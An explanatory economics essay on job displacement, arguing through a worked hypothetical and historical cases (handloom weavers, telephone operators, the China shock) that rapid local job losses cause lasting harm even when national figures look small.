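# The speed of job transitions: why rapid displacement harms workers and places even when national effects look small

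## Why a small national loss can be a large local one

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closes, shrinks or no longer needs the work done, rather than because of anything the worker did. Trade causes it when imports undercut a local factory, and technology causes it when a machine or program takes over the work. Economists study it because the workers and towns that lose jobs can stay poorer for decades even when the country as a whole gains. The best-known case is the China shock, the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the early 1990s to about 2010, which hit factory towns in the American South and Midwest especially hard. Much of the current interest comes from artificial intelligence, which may displace office workers as imports displaced factory workers, and may do so much faster.

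Much of the explanation is arithmetic. A hypothetical country with 150 million jobs, roughly as many as the United States, loses 2 million of them, all in places that had 10 million. The loss is 1.3 percent of jobs nationally, small enough to be hard to notice in an ordinary year's statistics, but 20 percent of jobs in the places where it happens.

### Displacement and ordinary churn

Some firms close or cut staff while others open and hire, so total employment may hardly move even as many jobs end. Economists call this normal flow churn. In the United States, shrinking and closing private employers shed 7.29 million jobs in the first quarter of 2026, while growing and newly opened ones added 7.38 million, for a net gain of 88,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics*. Losses over the whole of 2025 came to about 30 million: 7.2 million in the first quarter,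 roughly 7.9 million in the second and 7.6 million in the third (*Business Employment Dynamics*, 2026), and 7.2 million in the fourth (the Bureau's fourth-quarter release).

Job losses can look small when compared with a large enough total. In National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024), Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, compared estimates of 90,000 to 200,000 jobs lost each year to Chinese imports with the five million workers who leave their employers in a typical month. The comparison is a fair check on alarm, but five million is about the largest denominator available, and most of it isn't job loss. Of the 5.1 million separations in October 2025, 2.9 million were quits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). The monthly total has barely changed since, with 5.2 million separations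 and 5.4 million hires reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

A closer comparison is with other displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Worker Displacement* (2026), counted 7.4 million people aged 20 and over who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because a plant or company closed or moved, work ran short, or the employer abolished the position. That is about 2.5 million a year. If the invented country loses its 2 million jobs over two years, the yearly loss equals 3 percent of the 30 million measure of churn, but 40 percent of normal displacement. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one can make the loss look small or large.

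Displacement is also harder on people than the word "churn" suggests. Of the 3.3 million displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66.1 percent were working again in January 2026, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier, even though there was no recession in those years.

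If churn runs at the same rate everywhere, the hard-hit places normally lose about 2 million of their 10 million jobs a year and gain about 2 million. A shock that eliminates another million a year raises their losses by half. People who lose their jobs to ordinary churn already need the 2 million new ones, so a place can absorb the shock only with the jobs it can add beyond those, which are far fewer.

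### What counts as a place

A local labour market is the area in which a person can change jobs without moving house. It often crosses county lines, since many people live in one county and work in the next. American researchers therefore mostly use commuting zones, groups of counties that the Department of Agriculture first drew up in the 1980s. *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*, from the USDA Economic Research Service, describes the current method. To measure the tie between two counties, statisticians add up the commuters going in both directions and divide by the smaller county's workforce. They merge the pair with the strongest tie, then the next, and stop when the average tie falls below about 2.3 percent. The 1990 map had 741 zones, and a preliminary map for 2020 has 592.

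The cut-off is a judgement call, and the results can be odd. The preliminary map put San Diego in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, nine hours away by car. For most of the country, though, a zone reasonably approximates the area where a laid-off worker might look for work.

Economists have learned that losses from trade often stay in the places where they first occur. These losses would matter little if workers moved easily between industries and regions, as economists once reasonably assumed. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) illustrates the older reasoning with furniture. If factories closed in North Hickory, North Carolina, the former furniture workers there would end up little worse off than people with similar skills in Houston or Miami, because the loss would spread across everyone who does that kind of work.

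Researchers usually judge whether a place has recovered by its employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job. The unemployment rate is less useful because it counts only people who are looking for work, so it falls when they stop looking. Suppose that 14 million working-age people live in the hard-hit places and 210 million in the whole country. The employment rate then starts at 71.4 percent in both.

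### Speed

Now suppose the hard-hit places can add new jobs equal to 2 percent of their original total each year, or 200,000, beyond normal replacement. If the 2 million jobs disappear evenly over ten years, the new jobs offset the 200,000 lost each year, and the total number of jobs in those places stays the same.

If the same 2 million jobs go over two years, the places lose a million a year and still replace only 200,000. They are short 800,000 jobs after the first year and 1.6 million, or 16 percent, after the second. By then the local employment rate has dropped from 71.4 to 60 percent, while the national rate is 70.7 percent, which most people would read as a mild slowdown. The losses then stop, but at 200,000 jobs a year the gap takes eight more years to close. The total loss is 8 million job-years, where a job-year is one job missing for one year.

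Speed here means the number of jobs a place loses per year divided by the number it can replace per year. A shortfall of jobs opens only when speed is above 1, because the place is then losing jobs faster than it can replace them.

| Years over which 2 million jobs go | Jobs lost per year | Speed | Largest gap | Job-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 1 | none | none |
| 5 | 400,000 | 2 | 1.0 million (10 percent) | 5 million |
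| 2 | 1 million | 5 | 1.6 million (16 percent) | 8 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 10 | 1.8 million (18 percent) | 9 million |

If *L* jobs are lost over *T* years and *r* are refilled per year, the largest gap is *L* − *rT*, and the job-years lost are half of that gap multiplied by *L*/*r*. The last job comes back in year ten in every row, because 2 million divided by 200,000 is ten however quickly the losses arrive. A faster shock therefore makes the years before full recovery worse without delaying it. Most of the added job-years lost come from the early acceleration. Shortening the period of losses from ten years to five adds 5 million lost job-years, while shortening it from two years to one adds only another million.

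The speed of a loss is distinct from its size, concentration and permanence, though people often confuse them. In the example, a loss of 4 million jobs would be twice as big, but spread over twenty years it would still be 200,000 a year, and no gap would open. Concentration affects how many jobs can be refilled each year. If the 2 million losses fall evenly across all 150 million jobs, and every place can refill 2 percent, the country can refill 3 million a year, so even losing all 2 million in a single year leaves no gap. Permanence is whether the old jobs return. If the employers had only suspended work, and the 1.6 million missing jobs all came back during the third year, the lost work would total 2.4 million job-years instead of 8 million.

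So a shock can be large or permanent and still do little harm of this kind. The harm comes when places lose jobs faster than they can replace them. Formal models rest on a similar idea. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) fixes the total number of displaced workers and the number the economy can retrain each year, and calculates that shortening the transition by 70 percent raises the share who leave the labour force for good from 8 to 26 percent.

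### Relative and national effects

Researchers compare places by their exposure to a shock, meaning how much of a place's activity the shock could affect, because they cannot observe the same country with and without it. A town full of furniture factories has high exposure to Chinese furniture, while a university town has almost none. The shock's relative effect is the difference it makes between more and less exposed places. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that this effect does not by itself show whether the shock reduced national employment.

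By the end of the second year, the hard-hit places in the invented country have lost 16 percent of their jobs, or 1.6 million. If the other places lose none, the national loss is also 1.6 million, and the difference between the two groups of places is 16 percentage points. But cheaper goods might let firms elsewhere expand and hire 1.6 million people. The national loss is then zero and the difference is 17 points. Or the hard-hit places might buy less from the other places, which then lose 1 percent of their jobs. The national loss is then 3 million and the difference is 15 points. A researcher who measures a difference of 15 to 17 points, with some statistical error, can't tell which of the three cases occurred. The hard-hit places lose 16 percent of their jobs in all three, so a national total of zero would be little comfort to their residents.

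### How a place adjusts

A place that has lost jobs can gain new ones, and its wages can fall, which may attract employers. People can also move away, or stay and stop working. Foschi, House and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, use an identity to keep track: employment equals population, times the share of the population in the labour force, times the share of the labour force with a job. If employment falls, at least one of the three must fall too.

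The example of the invented country accounts only for new jobs. It leaves out wages, migration, lost local spending and workers who stop looking for work, and later evidence bears on each.

Blanchard and Katz's *Regional Evolutions* (1992), the classic study of wages and migration, followed US states over four decades. After a bad shock, wages in a state fell and took about ten years to return to normal. The lower wages attracted some jobs, but not enough to replace those lost. Unemployment still returned to normal within five to seven years because workers left.

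A place's employment rate can recover because people without work move away, even if no jobs return. In the hypothetical places at their worst point, 8.4 million of the 14 million working-age people have jobs. If about 2.2 million of those without work moved away, the employment rate would return to 71.4 percent. The places would have recovered by the usual measure, but they would have 16 percent fewer working-age people than before.

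Researchers disagree about whether Americans still move like this. Foschi and colleagues find that changes in unemployment account for about 80 percent of the change in local employment in the year of a shock, but that after five years about 60 percent comes from changes in population. They find no decline since the 1950s in how strongly people respond. By contrast, Autor and colleagues found that after the China shock, only the foreign-born and natives aged 25 to 39 left on net, and most of the loss took the form of lower employment. The kind of shock can't fully explain the difference, since Chinese imports are one of the four sources of local job changes that Foschi and colleagues use.

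Lost local spending adds to the initial job losses. Hanson (2026), in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs*, describes how displaced workers fail to replace their earnings and spend less at local businesses, after which house prices fall and the town collects less tax. Suppose that every five jobs lost in the invented places lead to the loss of one more, perhaps in a restaurant. The total loss rises by a fifth, to 2.4 million, but the job-years lost rise by half, from 8 million to 12 million, because the gap is deeper and takes longer to close. Central banks can do little about this because, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* points out, interest rates apply to the whole country, not just to the places in a slump.

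The refill rate is also the least certain number in the example. A town with falling house prices and a shrinking budget may struggle to attract employers as quickly as before. If the rate is 1 percent a year instead of 2, the two-year shock results in 18 million lost job-years and the jobs take twenty years to replace. Even the ten-year version ends with a million jobs still not replaced. A slower loss is safe only if the place can replace jobs at about the same pace. Pittsburgh replaced steel with health care, life sciences and robotics, but by Hanson's account this took more than a generation.

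Some workers who lose their jobs stop looking for another. *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, a Census Bureau working paper by Andrew Foote, Michel Grosz and Ann Stevens, traces where people went when a local labour force shrank after mass layoffs. Migration, retirement and disability insurance accounted for more than half of the decline. The rest was people who had dropped out of the labour force in some other way, and that group grew during and after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. A count of jobs doesn't show these departures, because a job that opens eight years after a factory closes offsets a lost one whoever takes it, and it may well go to somebody who was still at school when the factory closed.

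## What was believed about displaced workers before the China shock, 1820 to 2000

For most of the two centuries before the China shock, economists expected displaced workers to find new work without much lasting harm. The oldest form of this belief, compensation theory, holds that a machine that removes jobs also creates enough demand to replace them. Cheaper goods may sell in such quantities that the industry hires more people than before, or buyers may spend what they save on other things, so that other industries hire more people.

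### Ricardo changes his mind

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the English economist David Ricardo used stockings to illustrate the theory that machinery does not reduce the demand for labour. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half of the workers lose their jobs. But the capital that paid their wages still exists, and its owner wants a return on it, so he hires people to make something else. Ricardo believed this for years. He told the House of Commons so in 1819, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Two years later, he retracted the view in a new chapter in the third edition of his book, writing that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to workers.

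His new argument rests on a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for the year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods. He still has £20,000 of capital and has made his £2,000 profit, but much of the capital is now in the machine. Once he has spent his profit, he has £5,500 left for wages, enough to employ 42 percent of the people he employed before. From then on, the machine and the smaller workforce need to bring in only £7,500 a year to keep his profit the same, so he loses nothing by the change.

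The old view wrongly assumed that whatever made capitalists richer also enlarged the fund that paid wages. Ricardo did not think the damage had to be permanent. Cheaper goods would let the capitalist save more out of the same profit, then invest the savings and hire again. Ricardo also admitted that his example was harsher than reality because it supposed that the machine arrives suddenly and spreads widely. Real inventions, he wrote, are gradual, and mostly affect where new savings go instead of pulling existing capital out of wages. So even in the chapter that made him famous as a pessimist, the harm to workers depends heavily on how fast machinery is introduced. He opposed any attempt to discourage machinery, because the capital would go abroad and employ nobody in England.

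Nassau Senior, another English economist, accepted Ricardo's example but thought such cases were rare. His *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) argued that machinery could lower the general rate of wages in only two situations. In the first, which was Ricardo's, workers build machines when they would otherwise have made goods for workers to consume. In the second, the machine itself consumes more of those goods than it produces. (Ricardo had an example of this too, in which a farmer replaces men with horses and feeds the horses what the men used to eat.) But wages in a single trade could collapse without moving the general rate much, and wages in one trade had been collapsing for a generation when Senior gave his lectures.

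### The handloom weavers

Ricardo had good reason to be optimistic at first. Britain's first great wave of textile machinery, in spinning, went much as compensation theory predicts. Turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Some hand spinners lost their livelihoods, but the cheap yarn created work for weavers, who still wove by hand. People could learn weaving quickly and do it at home, and many former spinners took it up. By 1788 Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

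Then factories began to install power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson bring together the surviving figures, mostly from a wage historian named Wood and from parliamentary inquiries:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Average weekly wage (old pence) | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 75 | at least 100,000 by 1833 |

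Weavers' weekly wages fell by 59 percent in fourteen years, and by more than half after adjusting for prices. A parliamentary committee that took evidence from weavers in the 1830s measured the decline by how much food a week's earnings could buy. Around 1800 they bought on average 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat, and by the early 1820s only 103 pounds.

Yet the number of weavers rose as their pay collapsed, and nearly all of the harm came through wages. Anyone who judged the trade by counting jobs would have thought it was thriving until about 1820 and stable for the next decade.

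The historian David Landes thought weavers kept working at home out of obstinacy, because they preferred independence to better pay under factory discipline. Wages partly support him. Factory hands earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820, which was half of a weaver's pay in 1806 but a quarter more than a weaver's by 1820, and many weavers still stayed at home. The long hours and unhealthy conditions in the mills gave them reason to. But Acemoglu and Johnson think that most of them had nowhere to go. Power-loom factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming.

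The power loom's part in the fall of handloom weavers' wages is less clear than the usual story suggests. Wages fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, but 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820, when there was only one power loom for every seventeen handloom weavers. In the first decade of the century, the machine had hardly been faster than a person. Something else must have been pushing wages down as well. One possible cause is the 56,000 extra people who had entered the trade, which was open to anyone. The end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 may also have contributed, since Ricardo argued that peace lowers wages by sending soldiers and sailors back into the labour market. The power loom did more to keep the trade from recovering. By the mid-1820s it was about seven and a half times as productive as a handloom.

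These changes were slow. Power looms took twenty years to go from 2,400 to 100,000, which in principle gave older weavers time to retire and their children time to choose other work. The time helped them little because the refill rate, in the terms of the invented country, was too low to make even a slow loss safe. The cotton districts did not add other jobs nearly fast enough until factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s.

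### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that workers outside weaving gained little for decades, which is harder to reconcile with compensation theory than the ruin of the weavers alone. He calls the period of the early Industrial Revolution when output per worker grew but wages barely rose "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's industrial towns in 1845.

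The objections are mostly about measurement. A real wage is a money wage divided by the price of what workers buy, and the records for both are patchy. Allen's prices are close to those of Charles Feinstein, an earlier pessimist, while Gregory Clark has compiled price and wage series that make the period look better. Acemoglu and Johnson compare the main estimates for 1770 to 1833. Real wages rose by 21 percent using Feinstein's wage series and by 40 percent using Clark's. A national measure that Kelly and colleagues (2023) built from farm wages in each county rose by 8 percent with Allen's prices and by 13 percent with Clark's.

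So the choice of price index, which historians argued about for decades, changes that last estimate by only five points. The choice of wage data matters more. Even Clark's 40 percent rise over 63 years is only about half a percent a year. The optimists and pessimists also disagree about when wages started to rise. Clark's figures suggest the 1810s, while Allen's and Feinstein's suggest the mid or late 1820s at the earliest. Nearly everyone accepts that wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s.

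The case that machinery caused the pause is weaker. War drove up the price of grain, harvests failed, and the population grew faster than it ever had, all of which would have held living standards down even without power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson add a political cause. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together, so employers could keep most of the gains from the machines. They also argue that the new technology of the period mainly took over work people already did. Technologies that gave people new kinds of work became important with the railways in the 1830s, and common only after about 1850.

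The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues note that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. Economists use the term "adjustment lag" for the time between a loss of jobs and the recovery of employment or earnings. When the lag is about forty years, compensation theory can be right that the country will recover, but the recovery comes too late to help the people who were working when the machines arrived.

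### Telephone operators

Compensation worked much better for American women after 1920, though mostly not for those who lost their jobs. Telephone operator was then among the most common jobs for American women, because someone had to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and nearly all of its operators were young, white and American-born. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators in more than half of the network with dials and mechanical switches.

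AT&T switched to dial one city at a time, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) use this in *Answering the Call of Automation* to measure the effect on young women's work. They study 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940, usually with the whole city changing at once. They compare the change in young women's work after a switch with the change over the same years in cities that still had operators. This comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where jobs were already booming. Bigger cities did switch first, so they adjust for size, and they find no sign that employment was already moving differently in cities about to switch. Some of the timing looks close to arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

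After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The lost jobs were about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city. Since most operators stayed only a few years, the change may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the young women who came along later.

To find out what happened to incumbent workers (those already in the job when the shock arrived), Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individual women from one census to the next. This is difficult because women usually changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that users of the genealogy website FamilySearch had already linked to census records. They matched each operator with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race and family situation.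 Then they checked whether operators fared worse compared with these neighbours in cities that had switched than in cities that had not.

Ten years later, telephone operators in cities that switched to dial service were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working. Among women who still had jobs, the switch put them in occupations that paid about 5 percent less and made them 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid one. These figures may understate the loss in pay, because the census did not ask about earnings until 1940 and Feigenbaum and Gross had to assign each woman the typical pay of her occupation. A former operator in a badly paid secretarial job therefore counts as an average secretary. They also cite a 1933 government survey of 78 operators who had lost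 their jobs in two cities. A year later 51 were working again, many of them after a spell of unemployment and for lower wages.

The next generation had an easier time. The share of young women with jobs barely changed after a switch, rising by 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so we can't quite rule out that employment fell by the full 0.66 points that the lost operator jobs represented. But other work clearly grew. As a share of all young women with jobs, operators fell by 1.5 points, while restaurant workers rose by 0.8 and typists and secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties tended to become secretaries for similar pay, while teenagers more often became waitresses for lower pay.

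Telephone calls did not get cheaper, so lower prices, the explanation compensation theory would offer, do not account for this. Phone companies typically raised their rates when they brought in dials, and the time saved was less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. The industry also did not hire more young women for other work. Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in young women's wages either, although their data could miss a change as large as 10 percent. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed a secretary, typist or stenographer before. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had suddenly become available. They reach this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, so it is less secure than their finding about the jobs themselves.

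It also did not happen everywhere. Young women's employment fell after a switch in cities where the first years of the Great Depression were worst. New jobs were slower to appear in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men.

National figures would not have shown most of this. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, so the occupation grew by a third while city after city was eliminating it. The total fell only in the 1930s, to 153,000. AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching completely. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that nearly everything else the company did depended on the operators, and that the machines at first paid for themselves only in large markets. The job therefore disappeared slowly across the country, even though it vanished abruptly in each city, where it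 made up a small share of young women's work.

### Why economists in the 1990s expected regions to recover

Young women entering the labour market in 1930 could take whatever jobs their city had, but a steelworker laid off in 1985 might find no suitable work within a hundred miles. Economists in the 1990s nevertheless thought the United States handled cases like the steelworker's fairly well, because Americans moved to find work.

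Blanchard and Katz supplied the main evidence. They found that a region's unemployment returns to normal within five to seven years because workers leave, and this became the standard account of how American regions adjust. Their study was prompted by Massachusetts, where unemployment rose from 3.2 percent in 1987, three points below the national rate, to 9.0 percent in 1991, more than two points above it. They wanted to know whether and when such a state returns to normal.

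For every state, Blanchard and Katz tracked three quantities relative to the national figure: the growth of employment, the share of the labour force with a job, and the share of working-age people in the labour force. They then estimated how each one depends on all three over the previous two years. They treated an unexpected drop in employment as a shock and used the equations to estimate what usually follows. The data don't include migration, so they inferred it from the job losses that the other changes don't account for. If a state loses 100 jobs, and only 35 more of its people are unemployed or out of the labour force, the other 65 must have left the state.

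They estimate that for every 100 jobs a state loses, 30 more people are unemployed in the first year, 5 have stopped looking for work, and 65 have left the state. The last figure is on the high side because it comes from employers' records, which count jobs, so a person who loses one of two jobs is counted as having left. Using a household survey instead lowers the figure to 40.

An initial loss of 1 percent of a state's jobs grows to 2 percent after four years, then settles permanently at about 1.3 percent. Wages fall, but so do house prices, so the purchasing power of a week's pay hardly changes. People seem to leave much more because they can't find work than because the work pays badly.

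These findings depend on treating an unexpected fall in employment as a fall in employers' demand for workers. If people were moving to Arizona for the sunshine and jobs were following them, this would confuse cause and effect. Blanchard and Katz therefore also examined changes that clearly came from demand, such as cuts in defence contracts or national slumps in a state's main industries, and found similar results. A more serious limit is that, although their study covers four decades of employment, figures on who was in the labour force were available for most states only from 1976, so the migration result comes from 1978 to 1990.

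It is also an average over everyone in a state, and some people move much more readily than others. Bound and Holzer (1996), in *Demand Shifts, Population Adjustments, and Labor Market Outcomes during the 1980s*, separated workers by education and experience in 132 metropolitan areas. They predicted each area's change in employment over the decade from its mix of industries and how those industries did nationally. For example, they would predict weak employment in Detroit because car making did badly across the country, regardless of how Detroit's own population changed.

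When demand for labour in an area fell by 10 percent, the number of college graduates there fell by about 5 percent, but the number of people with a high-school education or less did not fall. The less educated workers' wages therefore fell more, by 7 percent compared with 4 percent for graduates, while local prices fell by only about 2 percent. Young people in both groups did leave. Among those with less than ten years' work experience, the number of graduates fell by 11 percent and the number of less educated workers by 6 percent.

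The people who stayed were therefore mostly older workers without degrees, who also make up much of the workforce in a declining factory town. The wage gap between college graduates and high-school workers grew by different amounts in New York and Detroit, and Bound and Holzer calculate that the shift in demand can account for about 40 percent of that difference. Their estimates are imprecise, and with only two censuses they can't say whether the stayers would have moved eventually. Later research also found that less educated workers did move in response to the rise and fall of coal. Still, Bound and Holzer's paper should have made economists more cautious about using Blanchard and Katz to predict what would happen to a town full of middle-aged machine operators.

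### Following the workers themselves

A state's unemployment rate can return to normal even if the people who lost their jobs never recover. Blanchard and Katz point out in a footnote that some older workers may respond to a slump by retiring early and never working again. Seven years later these workers no longer affect the figures, because by then they would have retired anyway.

Other economists followed workers instead of states. The best-known early study, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), used earnings records from Pennsylvania, where heavy industry shrank badly in the early 1980s. They compared long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with long-serving workers who kept theirs. The restriction to mass layoffs matters because a firm that dismisses one person may be getting rid of a weak worker, whose pay would have lagged anyway, while a firm that sheds much of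 its staff has to let good workers go too. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) note in *Places versus People* that workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than otherwise similar workers, whatever caused the layoff.

A loss like this, which outlasts the spell without work, is called scarring. Davis and von Wachter (2011) looked for it across the country in Social Security earnings records, again comparing laid-off workers with similar workers who had kept their jobs. They found that the losses were much larger for people laid off in a recession. Timing had also mattered for the telephone operators' successors, who found other jobs in most cities but not in those that the Depression had hit hardest.

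The harm extends to health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records and compared long-serving men who lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who did not. The displaced men died at higher rates. The difference was greatest soon after the layoff but remained many years later.

Comparing displaced workers with people who kept the same job throughout a study can exaggerate the losses from a layoff, because some of the displaced would have lost or left their jobs later anyway. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated losses but hardly eliminate them.

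A layoff can permanently lower a capable worker's pay because part of the old wage depended on the old employer. A hypothetical machinist earns $1,000 a week after fifteen years at one plant. Perhaps $150 of that is for knowing the plant's own machines and customers, which no other employer needs. Another $100 might come from seniority, because the plant's pay scale rises with years of service, and another $100 from working for a firm that pays everyone well. If the plant lays the machinist off, all $350 is lost at once.

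The machinist can rebuild skills in a new job, but that takes years, and a 55-year-old may not have enough working years left. The loss is greater when the old skills have little use elsewhere in the economy, a problem economists call skill specificity. Seniority also builds up again, but only if the new job lasts, and many firms lay off their newest workers first. Time alone does not restore the premium for working at a high-paying firm. The machinist has to be hired by another such firm, and few are hiring when an industry is shrinking or the country is in recession.

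This is also why retraining can disappoint. A good course might replace the $150 of skill, but it would not directly restore the other $200. The telephone operators had the same trouble because a city usually had one telephone company. When it stopped needing operators, a woman with ten years at the switchboard could rarely use her experience at a rival.

The evidence on regions is consistent with the evidence on workers. A steelworker who moves from Pittsburgh to Houston and takes a job at two-thirds of the old wage helps bring down Pennsylvania's unemployment rate but still earns a third less. Yet economists thinking about trade in the 1990s still reasoned as in the furniture example, and Autor and colleagues recall that the models of the time predicted little more than somewhat lower relative pay for low-wage workers across the country. By 1993, when Chinese exports were just beginning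 to surge, workers in import-competing industries had already been losing jobs to foreign competition for years, and the Pennsylvania study was in print.

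## Measuring the China shock, 1991 to 2016

In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, extended his market reforms to foreign trade and investment. Chinese factories' exports had been growing since the 1980s, but from a very low base. In 1991 China supplied 3.1 percent of the manufactured goods exported worldwide. By 2015 it supplied 17.6 percent (Autor and colleagues, 2021), though the figure had fallen to 14.2 percent by 2018. Its share of the world's other exports, such as crops and minerals, averaged 2.3 percent and showed no trend.

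Most of the causes of the shock lay inside China. Over 150 million people moved from the countryside to the cities, private firms took over from inefficient state-owned ones, and factories adopted foreign technology that the government had previously banned. The best-known event, China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, mainly removed the risk that US tariffs on Chinese goods would go back up. The United States had been charging its ordinary low tariffs on those goods since 1980.

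China's manufacturing exports outgrew the rest of the world's by 8.2 percentage points a year from 1991 to 2001 and by 8.4 points from 2001 to 2010, after which the lead vanished. The growth rate hardly changed in 2001, but the same rate on a bigger base means many more goods. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2013), which set the pattern for most later work, reports that American imports from China, in 2007 dollars, rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000 and $330 billion in 2007. Imports grew by about $11 billion a year in the 1990s and $30 billion a year after 2000, so the shock to American factories nearly tripled in speed.

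### Why economists expected modest losses

In 1991, low-income countries together supplied only 9 percent of America's manufactured imports. After years of debate over whether trade explained rising wage inequality, most economists had concluded that technology mattered more. In the standard models, any loss was also spread thinly, as in the furniture example.

The models also assumed that a country pays for its imports with exports, so jobs lost in furniture would reappear in another export industry, such as aircraft. China did not buy nearly enough for this to happen. In 2007 it sold the United States $330 billion of goods and bought $57 billion. Because the models assumed full employment, researchers mostly looked for harm to wages and paid less attention to whether people were working.

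### How the exposure measure works

Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States. They needed to know how hard Chinese imports hit each one, but nobody records which imported chair displaced which American worker. So they took the growth in imports from China in each of 397 manufacturing industries and divided it among places according to where the industry's workers were:

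exposure of place *i* = sum over industries *j* of (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ᵢ)

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the number of people in place *i* who work in industry *j*, *L*ⱼ is the number who work in that industry nationally, Δ*M*ⱼ is the growth in imports from China in that industry, and *L*ᵢ is the total number of workers in place *i*. The result is in dollars of new imports per local worker.

Two invented towns each have 100,000 people of working age, 70,000 workers and 14,000 factory jobs. Imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion, and the American furniture industry employs 500,000 people, so the growth is $20,000 per furniture worker. Imports of Chinese food grow by $300 million, and the American food industry employs 1.5 million people, so the growth is $200 per food worker. The first town has 7,000 workers in each industry, so its share of the import growth is $141.4 million. Dividing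 that by the town's 70,000 workers gives an exposure of $2,020 per worker. In the second town, all 14,000 factory workers process food, so its exposure is $40 per worker.

Both towns have the same amount of manufacturing, so their exposure differs only because of what they make. Real places also differed largely for this reason. The share of local jobs in manufacturing explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, and the main estimates adjust for it, so they mostly compare places with similar manufacturing shares but different industries, such as furniture and food. Among large commuting zones, Providence, Rhode Island, was among the most exposed from 2000 to 2007, with about $3,500 of new imports per worker, and Orlando, Florida, was the least exposed, with about $400.

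### Why other countries' imports come in

A town's exposure can rise for reasons unrelated to China. If Americans suddenly want more computers, imports from China go up, but American computer makers also hire, so a simple comparison would make Chinese imports look harmless.

To get around this, the 2013 study recalculated every town's exposure using Chinese sales to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If a Chinese furniture factory becomes more efficient, it sells more to both Germans and Americans, but a purely American rise in demand for computers does not change what Germans buy. The recalculated measure also uses each town's industries from ten years earlier, in case local firms had already cut jobs in anticipation of Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues then used this measure as what economists call an instrument,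 keeping only the part of American exposure that it predicts.

Using the instrument more than triples the estimated fall in manufacturing employment. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker is associated with a fall of 0.17 percent of the working-age population without the instrument and 0.60 percent with it. Perhaps a quarter of the difference comes from correcting errors in the local employment counts, and the rest from removing the effect of American demand. The larger estimate therefore depends on the instrument being a good one.

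The estimate is causal only if the American industries in which China gained most across the rich world were not already heading for trouble. Demand might move together across rich countries, as it did for building materials during the housing booms of the 2000s. That would mostly make the estimate understate the damage, and the effect seems small: dropping steel, glass and cement from the data moves the estimate from 0.60 to 0.57, and dropping computers raises it to 0.68. Autor and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out two other explanations. American furniture makers, for example, may have been falling behind, which would have led Germans as well as Americans to buy more from China. Or the same new machines may have been shrinking labour-intensive industries in every rich country at once. Their main reply is that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8.0 percent a year from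 1998 to 2007, twice the American rate, which makes China the obvious place to look for the cause.

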